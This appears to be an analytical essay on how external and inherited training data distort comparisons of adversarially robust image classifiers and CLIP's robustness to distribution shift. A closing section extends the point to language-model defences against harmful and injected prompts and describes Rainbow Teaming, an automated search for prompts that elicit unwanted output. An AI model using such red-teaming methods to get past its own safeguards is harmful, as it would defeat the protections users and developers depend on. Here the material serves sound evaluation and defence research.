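Even when a paper reports the data condition of every model, the size of its lead can depend on which methods it is compared with. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2022) claims that its WideResNet-70-16 beats all earlier methods that use no additional datasets by 7.23 points on CIFAR-10. Against methods that do use them, the lead is 3.95 points. A later paper that quotes only the larger figure makes the lead look almost twice as large. RobustBench does not list the model, so both leads rest on the paper's own evaluation.

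An undisclosed data source also distorts estimates of how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. External data raises the clean accuracy of a robust model by several points but hardly changes that of an ordinary one. For a WideResNet-28-10, robust training lowers clean accuracy by about eleven points without external data, but only five or six with it. A reader who did not know about the external data might think that a new defence had halved the drop.

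*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary classifiers. It calculates its reference scores twice, once from all ordinary models and once from only those trained without extra data, so readers can see whether the extra data changes the result.

### Data inherited from another model

Many defences start from a network that another group has already trained. The new component may need no extra data at all, but the finished model still depends on everything the original network learned from. Its score has two parts:

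$$s_{\text{finished}} = s_{\text{base}} + \Delta.$$

The new defence contributes only $\Delta$, the gain over the baseline score $s_{\text{base}}$. The baseline score already includes the effect of any external data, so a reader who compares the finished model with an unrelated one credits the defence with the effect of that data as well as $\Delta$.

The Stable Neural ODE is a clear example. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, attach an extra layer near the end of an existing network. The layer treats the network's internal features $z$ as the state of a system that changes over time,

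$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt} = f_\theta(z(t)),$$

and passes on the state at a fixed time $T$. Training pushes the features of ordinary images towards stable equilibrium points, to which the system returns after a small disturbance. If an attack shifts the features slightly, the shift should then have died away by time $T$, before the last layer picks a class.

In the paper, Kang and colleagues attached this layer to a WideResNet-34-10 that another group had trained with the TRADES loss. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. The RobustBench entry uses a much stronger base network. The note beside the entry identifies it as a WideResNet-70-16 from Rebuffi and colleagues, with an identifier ending in "extra". The only listed model that matches this description was trained with external images and scores 66.58% under AutoAttack.

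With the new layer, the score under AutoAttack was 71.28%. A further attack reduced it to 64.20%, which is below the score of the base network alone. Had a reader compared the 71.28% with the 57.20% of the WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the apparent lead would have been 14.08 points:

$$14.08 = \underbrace{9.38}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{7.08}_{\text{weak attack}} - \underbrace{2.38}_{\text{new layer}}.$$

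The base network's lead accounts for 9.38 points, most of which probably come from its external data. Another 7.08 points are measurement error, which the five-part equation at the start of this section omits because it assumes the attack is equally effective on both models. Subtracting both leaves a slightly negative contribution from the new layer.

The additional attack was a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes altered images that fool the base network and then tries them on the finished model. If the new layer removed the effects of an attack, most of these images should not fool the finished model.

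Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* why an earlier transfer test missed the problem. Kang and colleagues had also transferred images from the base network, but they generated them with AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to fool the network. Because the base network was robust, most of the transferred images were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops once an image is misclassified, so even the successful alterations were often too weak to transfer. The re-test instead altered every image as strongly as the limit allowed.

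On the smaller TRADES-based model, this lowered robust accuracy from the reported 57.76% to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the base network. The re-test used only 1,000 images, so the 1.7-point difference is 17 images, which is weak evidence that the layer does harm. The re-test is much better evidence that the reported four-point gain was not real.

The original paper's results already suggested that the new layer mainly obstructed attacks that follow gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the least effective of AutoAttack's four attacks against the TRADES network, as one would expect, but the most effective against the version with the new layer.

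The same re-test covered eight other defences that adapt to each input at test time. For each one, Croce, Gowal and colleagues reported the base network's score next to the finished model's. Four of the nine defences, including the Stable Neural ODE, scored below a base that was already robust. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as its base, so the defence had added no measured robustness.

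More recent examples on RobustBench involve MeanSparse, an operation added to a finished network to suppress small variations in its features. Adding it to the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. The score then fell to 73.10% under a stronger test, which uses smooth approximations in place of steps that block gradients. On a second base network, the score rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, then fell to 68.94% under the stronger test. In both cases, RobustBench's note names the base model but does not mention the 300 million or 50 million generated images it was trained on. Readers have to find those in the base model's own row.

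An ensemble's results depend on the data used to train each of its members. The note on MixedNUTS lists the 50 million generated images used to train its robust classifier, but not the training data of its accurate classifier, which was pre-trained on large datasets. MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 95.19%, while the single WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, trained with the same number of generated images, reaches 93.25%. The accurate classifier's external data probably contributes to that lead, an effect that someone who looked only at robust accuracy would miss.

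Training data is harder to trace when it enters through a teacher or helper network, because that network isn't part of the finished model. Helper-based adversarial training, for example, requires a pre-trained model, so the data used to train that model also counts as data used for the result.

A defence can also use outside images after training. One of the nine defences in the re-test combines each test image with a collection of other images before classifying it. A complete list of training data would not include that collection.

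### Three ways a data source can go unreported

Authors may never report a data source, or may report it only in their code, a footnote or an appendix. They may also report it clearly, but later papers leave it out when they copy the score into their own tables. These omissions all affect the reader in the same way, but some are much more likely to be corrected than others.

A limited search found no documented case of a robustness paper that never reported an extra data source, and no survey that counts such cases. The closest figures come from VanillaBench, which found that 26.5% of robust CIFAR-10 models and 23.7% of robust CIFAR-100 models for the usual threat model use additional data. These percentages cover only known use, so they don't measure how often authors fail to mention extra data.

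The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a case would be hard to detect. A network's weights contain no list of its training images. An investigator could try membership inference, which uses a model's confidence on an image to guess whether that image was in the training set. Croce and colleagues tested this on the models in RobustBench and found that its success depended largely on how much better a model did on its training images than on new ones. External data narrows that difference, so the test would probably work worst on models trained with undisclosed external data.

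Readers can at least recover information that appears in code or an appendix. For their CIFAR-100 experiments, Kang and colleagues used an image classifier that others had pre-trained on ImageNet. They give the classifier's source and its clean accuracy of nearly 88% when describing the experimental setup, but mention the ImageNet pre-training only later, in a discussion of the results and in the supplementary material. The models they compare on CIFAR-100 have nearly the same clean accuracy, so they probably share the pre-trained network, which would make the comparison between them fair. But a reader who compared one of the scores in the table with that of a model trained on CIFAR-100 alone would not know that the two models were trained on different data.

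Code may retain little information about extra training data. In the RobustBench identifier for the Stable Neural ODE's base model, the only trace of 500,000 external images is the word "extra" at the end of a string of names and numbers.

Information gets lost between papers most easily when a table identifies models only by method name. The AWP paper states in its text which of its models use additional data, but its main results table labels the rows "TRADES-AWP", "RST-AWP" and so on, with no column for data. Someone who copies 60.05% into a new table under the heading "AWP" leaves out the fact that the model used external images, even though the original paper reported it.

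Similarly, the summary table by Croce, Gowal and colleagues gives the scores of the base networks but not their training data, and its column for external data refers only to images used at test time. Two of the base networks score 63.0% and 66.6%. RobustBench lists no model above 58.1% without external or generated images, so both almost certainly had extra data. The omission does not affect the paper's conclusions, because the paper compares each defence with its own base, but it would affect any ranking of the nine defences drawn from the table.

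None of these omissions shows an intention to mislead. They can also put a new method at a disadvantage. If a table doesn't mention that an older model used external data, the older method looks better than it is, and a better method trained on CIFAR-10 alone may appear to have failed.

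## What disclosure rules exist, and how well do they work?

The field's most visible disclosure rule is the extra-data flag on RobustBench. Of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 26 carry the flag. Another 22 were trained on generated images, and the maintainers record this in a note under the paper's title instead. Both depend largely on what authors report, because the maintainers can re-test a model to check its score but can't verify what data it was trained on. Broader documentation standards also include questions about data, but these are often so general that an author can comply without naming every source.

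### What RobustBench requires and what it checks

Croce and colleagues mark extra data because it "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". They use notes for other things that affect a comparison, such as whether a paper aimed for compact networks or fast training. A new entry has to meet three conditions:

1. Standard attacks must be able to test the model, so it must not, for example, run an optimisation loop at test time.
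2. A public paper, which may be a preprint, must describe the technique behind the results.
3. The authors must share the checkpoint, the file of trained weights, with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public.

None of these conditions mentions training data. The second might cover it, since the data is arguably part of the technique, but a paper can describe a training method in full and mention only in a footnote that the network started from pre-trained weights.

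The rules for scores are stricter because the maintainers re-test each model. Authors who have not supplied a checkpoint can get a temporary entry based on their own AutoAttack result, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

RobustBench's extra-data column allows only "yes" or "no", with no way to mark an entry as unverified. A "no" may mean that the authors confirmed they used nothing beyond the benchmark's training set, or that nobody reported anything else. The column for warnings about unreliable tests also allows "Unknown", which is the value for 31 of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

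### The rule behind the flag

Croce and colleagues name the most common form of extra data, the images that Carmon and colleagues released, but do not formally define the term. The leaderboard entries show how the maintainers apply the flag.

| Entry | How extra data entered | Flag | Data information in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 external images | On | None |
| *Using Pre-Training* | Weights pre-trained on ImageNet | On | None |
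| MixedNUTS | One of its two classifiers pre-trained on outside data | On | 50 million generated images, used for the other classifier |
| Stable Neural ODE | Base network trained with external images | On | Identifier of the base network |
| *Defending Against Image Corruptions* | Helper networks pre-trained on other datasets | On | The indirect use of extra data |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images | Off | Number of images |

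The fifth entry comes from RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions, which measures accuracy on images with defects such as noise or fog, with no attacker involved. According to the note, the model uses extra data "indirectly", through two networks pre-trained on outside data. One is a super-resolution network, which adds detail to a small image, and the other is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. The maintainers still set the flag, even though by this account the classifier's own training set contained no outside data.

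A model therefore seems to be flagged if real images from outside the benchmark influenced it by any route, but not if its only additional images came from a generator. The flag depends on where the data came from, not how much it helped, although Croce and colleagues justify the flag by the advantage that extra data gives. Among WideResNet-28-10 models, the best flagged one has a robust accuracy of 62.76%, while the best one trained with generated images has 67.73% and no flag. The flagged model that started from ImageNet weights scores 54.92%, lower than twelve models that have neither a flag nor a note about generated images.

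Under a rule based on origin, images from a generator trained on outside photographs should also set the flag. The CIFAR-10 notes don't name the generator, so readers have to open each paper to check what it was trained on. A million images from a commercial text-to-image model could have the same note as a million from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10.

None of the 26 CIFAR-10 entries flagged for using external data has a note that names the dataset or gives the number of external images. The flag is the same whether a model was trained on half a million extra photographs, was pre-trained on ImageNet, or is an ensemble with one pre-trained member. Yet the maintainers add a note when a model's attack limit differs from the standard one by about 1%.

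The flag and the note are sometimes misleading together. Readers of the MixedNUTS entry might assume that it is flagged because of the generated images in its note, but under the working rule, the reason must be the other classifier's pre-training.

The notes are more useful when they describe a specific problem. For one model on the corruption leaderboard, half of each training batch consisted of images with Gaussian noise, and the maintainers note that the test set, CIFAR-10-C, also contains Gaussian noise. This overlap makes the score harder to compare with others, even though the noisy images aren't extra data, and a yes-or-no flag could not have shown it.

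### Is the flag consistent?

RobustBench applies the rule consistently to most entries. All three vision transformers from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* have the flag on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. This fits the rule because the paper's method trains models on ImageNet and then fine-tunes them.

The flags have also been stable. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an older copy of the CIFAR-10 table as test material for a language model. That copy lists 94 of the 98 robust models, each with the same flag as in the newer table.

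The clearest inconsistency involves MeanSparse, the operation that can be added to a finished network. RobustBench flags both MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10 and the one on CIFAR-100, but none of their base networks, all of which trained on generated images. Unless the MeanSparse step itself used outside images, which none of the notes mentions, each entry has the same data condition as its base network and should have the same flag. A reader who compares the record CIFAR-10 model with its MeanSparse version might think the second had an advantage in data.

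Another entry is hard to judge from the table. *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* has no flag, and the only detail in its note is that it combines three models. Self-supervised pre-training means learning from images without using their labels. Leaving the flag off is correct only if the team pre-trained on CIFAR-10 images alone.

Three doubtful flags among the 136 robust models on the two leaderboards is a low error rate. However, comparing rows only reveals contradictions within the table, so it can't detect a missing flag on a model whose authors never mentioned their extra data, which would be the more serious failure.

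### How many models used extra data

*VanillaBench* reports that about a quarter of CIFAR-10 models and about a quarter of CIFAR-100 models use additional data. Both shares match the number of flags exactly. The paper says the flag marks data "beyond the standard training set", which would also cover generated images. Adding the entries with a note about generated images roughly doubles both shares.

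| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on | 26 | 9 |
| Flag off, note about generated images | 22 | 10 |
| Neither | 50 | 19 |
| Share with flag | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| Share with flag or note | 49.0% | 50.0% |

Models with neither a flag nor a note about generated images are concentrated at the bottom of the rankings. On CIFAR-10, the top 37 models all have at least one of the two, and the best model without either scores 58.09%. On CIFAR-100, the top twelve all have at least one, and the best model without either scores 32.52%, compared with 42.66% for the top entry.

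*VanillaBench* also finds that 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional data, and calls the ImageNet ranking the "cleanest" of its four. That count also seems to rely only on flags, so some of the 29 models could still have been trained on generated images.

Readers who ignore the notes can badly misjudge what extra data contributes. Three papers have both a flagged and an unflagged CIFAR-10 model with the same architecture:

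- In *Uncovering the Limits*, the flagged WideResNet-70-16 scores 8.7 points higher than the unflagged one.
- In the paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, the difference for that architecture is 2.4 points.
- In the paper on helper-based adversarial training, the difference for a small network, PreActResNet-18, is 0.6 points.

The gap between the flagged and unflagged models ranges from half a point to nearly nine, but only the first pair compares external data with no extra data. In the other two, the unflagged model was trained on a million generated images, so those gaps don't measure the effect of adding extra data.

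### How the flag changes the apparent rate of progress

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to track real progress in adversarial robustness. The apparent progress depends heavily on which entries the reader leaves out. The table shows each year's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with years taken from RobustBench's venue column.

| Year | All entries (%) | Without flag (%) | Without flag or note on generated images (%) |
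|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 53.08 | 53.08 |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 57.14 | 57.14 |
| 2021 | 66.56 | 66.10 | 57.71 |
| 2022 | 65.79 | 63.35 | 58.04 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 71.07 | No entries |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 73.71 | 58.09 |

Across all entries, the best score rose by 7.8 points between 2020 and 2024. Excluding flagged models to isolate the progress from better training methods increases the rise to 16.6 points, because generated images became common after 2020 and using them does not get a model flagged. Also excluding models with a note about generated images reduces the rise to 0.95 points, or 95 test images.

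The last figure somewhat understates the progress in training methods, because the best model of 2020 without extra data was a WideResNet-70-16 and the best of 2024 was a much smaller WideResNet-34-20. For networks of equal size, the gains are a little larger. WideResNet-34-20 went from 56.82% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024, and WideResNet-34-10 from 56.17% in 2020 to 58.04% in 2022. Teams may also have put less effort into training without extra data once generated images were available. Even so, training methods alone have added only one or two points since 2020, which the flag by itself would not show.

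Both the flag and the notes are easily lost when people reuse the results. The task in *Initial Query*, a test of a language model rather than a study of robustness, is to extract the best defence of each year as a list of years and robust accuracies, such as 69.71% for 2024. This format leaves no room to note that the 2024 model is an ensemble that used extra data.

The same information is missing from RobustBench's software. The table of downloadable CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues distribute lists each model's identifier, paper, accuracies, architecture and venue, but has no notes and no column for extra data. Some identifiers hint at it. Six of the 24 flagged models in the table have "extra" in their identifier, and nine of the 22 with a note about generated images have "ddpm". A researcher can load any of these models with one line of code and build a new defence on it without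 seeing the flag.

### Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results from across machine learning, also marked results that used additional data. *VanillaBench* relies on this mark to separate ordinary classifiers trained with additional data from those trained without it, but warns that the mark is applied inconsistently to self-supervised pre-training on the benchmark's own images.

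The ImageNet results suggest that some models trained on additional data are not marked as such. The best ordinary classifier scores 91.00% and the median of the ten best is 89.85%, whether or not models marked as using additional data are excluded. *VanillaBench* attributes the 91.00% to CoCa, which the title of CoCa's paper describes as an image-text foundation model. Such a model learns from images paired with text, and ImageNet provides class labels, not captions. It is much more likely that Papers with Code did not mark CoCa as using additional data than that an unmarked model happened to reach exactly the same score. If so, the ImageNet reference scores "without extra data" include at least one model trained on a great deal of it.

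Papers with Code could also read model descriptions that authors stored alongside their code. model-index's *How it works* documents the format, in which every field except the model's name is optional. model-index's full example, for an image classifier called Inception v3, lists the training data only as "ImageNet", but gives the exact number of parameters (23,834,568) and the type and number of graphics cards. Authors can add their own fields, such as one for a generator or a labelling model, but Papers with Code automatically recognised and compared only the common fields.

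### Checklists, datasheets and model cards

The best-known guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by Carlini and colleagues (2019), focuses on attacks. It advises researchers to state a precise threat model, design attacks tailored to their own defence, and release their code and trained models. Following this advice makes a score much more trustworthy, but researchers can follow it and still compare models trained on different data.

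NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to answer a checklist question about whether the paper gives the training and test details needed to understand the results. The question covers every part of the data condition but doesn't list the parts, so an author can honestly answer yes and still leave one out.

Datasheets and model cards are two widely used documentation formats. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its creators collected it and what it should and shouldn't be used for. A datasheet for Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images, for instance, could explain how the images were selected, screened and labelled, but it would not show which defences were trained on them. A model card describes a trained model and has a section on training data, so it is the natural place to list all the data used to train a defence. Whoever writes the card decides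 how much detail to give, and a card for a fine-tuned model may cover only the last stage of training.

### Why a checkpoint proves the score but not the data

Suppose $S$ is everything that a model learned from, $r$ the training settings and random choices, and $T$ the test set. Training produces weights $\theta$, and an evaluator then measures robust accuracy from those weights:

$$\theta = A(S, r), \qquad \text{score} = g(\theta, T).$$

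Anyone with the checkpoint has $\theta$ and can compute the score. The data $S$ does not appear in the second equation, so re-testing a model does not show whether its authors described $S$ correctly. An investigator would have to reverse the training process to recover $S$ from $\theta$, and many different datasets can lead to the same score.

Membership inference gets around this only partly. The simplest version guesses that the model has seen every image it classifies correctly. If half of the tested images come from the training set, this guess is right with probability

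$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracies on training and test images. For a model that is right on 70% of attacked training images and 60% of attacked test images, the guess is correct 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The confidence-based version that Croce and colleagues tested did not do much better.

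This is too weak to establish whether a model saw any one image, but it might work for a large set. An investigator who suspects that a model trained on a published set of external images could measure its robust accuracy on 10,000 of those images and on 10,000 similar ones that it can't have seen. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference of several points would be strong evidence.

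Similar images that the model has not seen are hard to find. Carmon and colleagues chose the Tiny Images pictures that most resembled CIFAR-10, so the remaining ones are less similar, and the collection is no longer available. For generated images, an investigator with access to the generator could draw new samples. But a model trained on hundreds of millions of generated images would probably do almost as well on new ones as on those it was trained on, so there might be no difference to detect. In either case, the investigator must already suspect a particular source.

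Retraining is a more direct check. A second team that uses the stated data and the original code should get within a fraction of a point of the published score. If its score is several points lower, the paper has left something out, though that could be a training setting rather than a data source. Many research groups can afford to retrain a small network but not to repeat the record CIFAR-10 run.

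## What can be compared when a model's training data is not published?

Anyone who can run a model can measure its accuracy, but without the training data, nobody outside the developer can tell how much of that accuracy is due to the training method. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for CLIP, an image-text model, by training similar models on data they could inspect. The same problem arises for language models defended against harmful prompts.

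OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web and has not published the collection. The model has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to match the images in each batch with their texts. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and CLIP picks the one that fits best. CLIP needs no labelled training images from the benchmark, so its results are called zero-shot.

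CLIP attracted attention because its accuracy held up on test sets that differ from ImageNet in style or setting. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for two versions of the same 50-layer network. The version trained on ImageNet scores 76.13% on ImageNet's photographs and 35.05% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The CLIP version scores 59.85% on ImageNet, about 16 points lower, and 60.51% on ImageNet-R, about 25 points higher.

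### Effective robustness

Changes of this kind are called natural distribution shifts. The test images are unmodified, but they come from a different source than the usual ones, and no attacker is involved. Accuracy under such a shift is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because a model that does better on ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

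$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ is a trend fitted to ordinary models,

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where expit is the inverse of logit, and $w$ and $b$ come from a regression. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

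In tests of 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and even that did not always work. Of two models trained on the same 300 million private Google images, one was 1.1 points above the trend and the other was 0.23 points below it.

CLIP did far better than earlier models under distribution shift. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that it closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. But CLIP differed from earlier models in its training images, use of text, loss function and size, so the comparison could not show which of these was responsible for the improvement.

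### Rebuilding CLIP with known data

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations by training their own models. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one group of models CLIP-style on the images and text, and another as ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, so learning from text had not made the models more robust, and neither group came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

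A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a published set of about 15 million Flickr images with English text. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues compared this model with a network that had no language model and had first learned from the images alone. They fine-tuned that network on 1.7 million of the images, which they labeled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

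Neither the wording of the class descriptions nor the type of loss function explained the gains. Earlier work had shown that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out size. The remaining explanation was the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images the set contains.

This conclusion applies to OpenAI's CLIP only by analogy, since the experiments did not include its 400 million training pairs. The rebuilt models were also much weaker. The one trained on the recovered ImageNet text scored 31.5% on ImageNet, about half the score of a typical OpenAI model. Crediting "the training distribution" could mean that diverse photographs teach a model something general, or simply that the training set includes sketches and paintings.

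### The choice of reference test

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned the measure. The trend $\beta$ depends on accuracy on ImageNet, which resembles the training data of only the models trained on it. When they compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, the YFCC models looked more robust, but the result reversed when they used held-out YFCC images as the standard test. A model scores relatively low on a standard test that is unlike its training data, so the trend predicts a low score under shift, and the model's actual score is higher than predicted.

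Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from two standard tests, one for each training set:

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big).$$

The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted test sets. Shi and colleagues used 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a published collection gathered from the web.

| Comparison | Models trained on | One standard test (points) | Two standard tests (points) |
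|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The advantage of the web-trained models almost disappears, and the predictions become much more accurate. In the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, the trend explains 98% of the variation, up from 22%. The method also works fairly well on downloaded models that were not used in the fit. For CLIP models that others had trained on LAION, average effective robustness falls from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remain on ImageNet-R.

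These results show that accuracy on drawings can be predicted from accuracy on LAION images, but LAION models may still be better at recognising drawings. LAION contains many drawings, so adjusting for accuracy on its images may remove part of the benefit being studied. The two-test measure is more useful for testing whether a training method adds anything beyond its data than for choosing a model to classify sketches.

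The method needs a test set that matches each model's training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't be applied directly to models with private training data, including the original CLIP.

### Copies and styles in the training data

Only a developer can search private training data for test images, and Radford and colleagues did so for 35 datasets. They removed test images that had a detected near-duplicate in the training data, then measured how much higher the score was on the full test set than on the remaining images. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the full-set score was rarely more than 0.1 points higher. The largest difference was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. A dataset for guessing the country where a photograph was taken had 21.5% overlap but a difference of only 0.2 points, perhaps because the accompanying training text often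 didn't mention the place.

Radford and colleagues could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million training examples. Missed duplicates would stay in the part of the test set treated as clean, raise its accuracy and make the inflation from duplicates look smaller than it was. Outsiders cannot repeat the search because the training data is not published.

CLIP's original training data is not published, but researchers can train the same kind of model on LAION, a public dataset, and study that instead. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, had near-duplicates in LAION. Only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. To remove LAION's advantage, they took a deduplicated LAION set of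 about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test drawing, they then deleted every image that resembled it more than its closest match in ImageNet did. They measured resemblance using the internal features of an existing CLIP model.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed 8.3 million images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.21%. Based on the trend for ImageNet models, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14%. Close matches therefore accounted for 5.4 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point advantage over that trend, and the researchers concluded that CLIP must benefit from other properties of its data.

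However, the deletion left many drawings in the training set. If a test image showed a sketched dog, sketches of other animals and objects could remain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimates that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned set were still renditions.

They therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and kept only the images that the classifiers could sort with 98% precision. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

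| Training images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not drop. The second row matters because a random sample of LAION also differs from the natural set in other ways, such as its share of ambiguous images. Replacing natural images with clear renditions was enough to recover all the lost accuracy. The pattern held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

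The later experiment showed that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends little on copies of the test drawings but heavily on having trained on drawings of some kind. The evidence covers only one kind of shift and models trained on LAION, and nobody outside OpenAI can count the drawings in CLIP's original training data. A result in the original CLIP paper also suggests that accuracy depends on having trained on similar images. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, worse than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels, and a search found almost no similar images in its training data.

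Searching the training data for duplicates of test images is not enough when comparing methods. A developer could truthfully report that the data contains no test images even if it contains millions of images in a style that was meant to be new to the model.

### Natural shifts and attacks

None of this shows that CLIP withstands an attacker. At the usual limit of 8/255, Wang, Jia and colleagues measured 0% accuracy for the 50-layer CLIP network under three white-box attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The ordinary ImageNet version did no better than 0.1%, so neither is robust in this sense. CLIP also lost far more accuracy than ordinary models did when the name of a wrong class appeared on the picture.

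In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested an open version of CLIP trained on 400 million real images. Its accuracy fell from 68.27% to 6.31% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to only 1/255. With the same limit, the accuracy of a 50-layer network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images fell from 80.12% to 16.71%. CLIP was not protected by having over 300 times as many training images. Similarly, training on external images without adversarial training gave 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

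Robustness to attacks does not carry over reliably to natural shifts either. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames, meaning they were that much more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the prediction was low because their ordinary accuracy was low, and the 50-layer models were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. If a paper calls a model "robust" because of CLIP-style results on natural shifts, those results should not appear in the same column as robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

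### Language models and familiar prompts

Developers defend language models against two main kinds of hostile text. Harmful prompts ask for content that the model should refuse to produce. Injected prompts are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page, and are meant to divert it from the user's task. Developers can train the model further or add a separate classifier to screen the text. Benchmarks measure the share of hostile prompts that the defence stops.

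Such a benchmark usually draws on a limited number of sources, each with its own topics, phrasing and style of attack. Suppose source $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the prompts and the defence stops a share $b_k$ of them. The score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \pi_k\, b_k.$$

Training on other prompts from the benchmark's sources raises $b_k$ for those sources, even if the training set contains no test prompts, but it may not raise the rate for other sources. For example, a defence might stop 60% of hostile prompts from every source until further training raises the rate to 95% for one source only. If that source supplies 90% of the benchmark, the score rises from 60% to 91.5%. If it supplies 20% of the hostile prompts that the system receives in use, the share stopped in use rises only to 67%.

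The numbers are invented, but the CLIP experiments exposed the same problem. Removing exact copies of test prompts leaves other prompts with the same topics and phrasing, just as removing copies of test drawings in the first CLIP experiment left other drawings. A fair split between training and test prompts therefore has to separate whole sources or types of attack, not just individual prompts.

Automatic prompt generation makes this separation harder. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for varied prompts that lead a language model to produce unwanted output. The search alters existing prompts, and a preference model helps decide which ones to keep. Samvelyan reports that the method helped both to evaluate and to improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

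A developer can reasonably use one method to generate prompts for both training and testing, since it should fix the weaknesses it finds. But a large improvement on those prompts after training would show only that the model had learned to resist prompts of that kind. Even prompts held out for testing come from the same search, with the same categories and the same definition of success.

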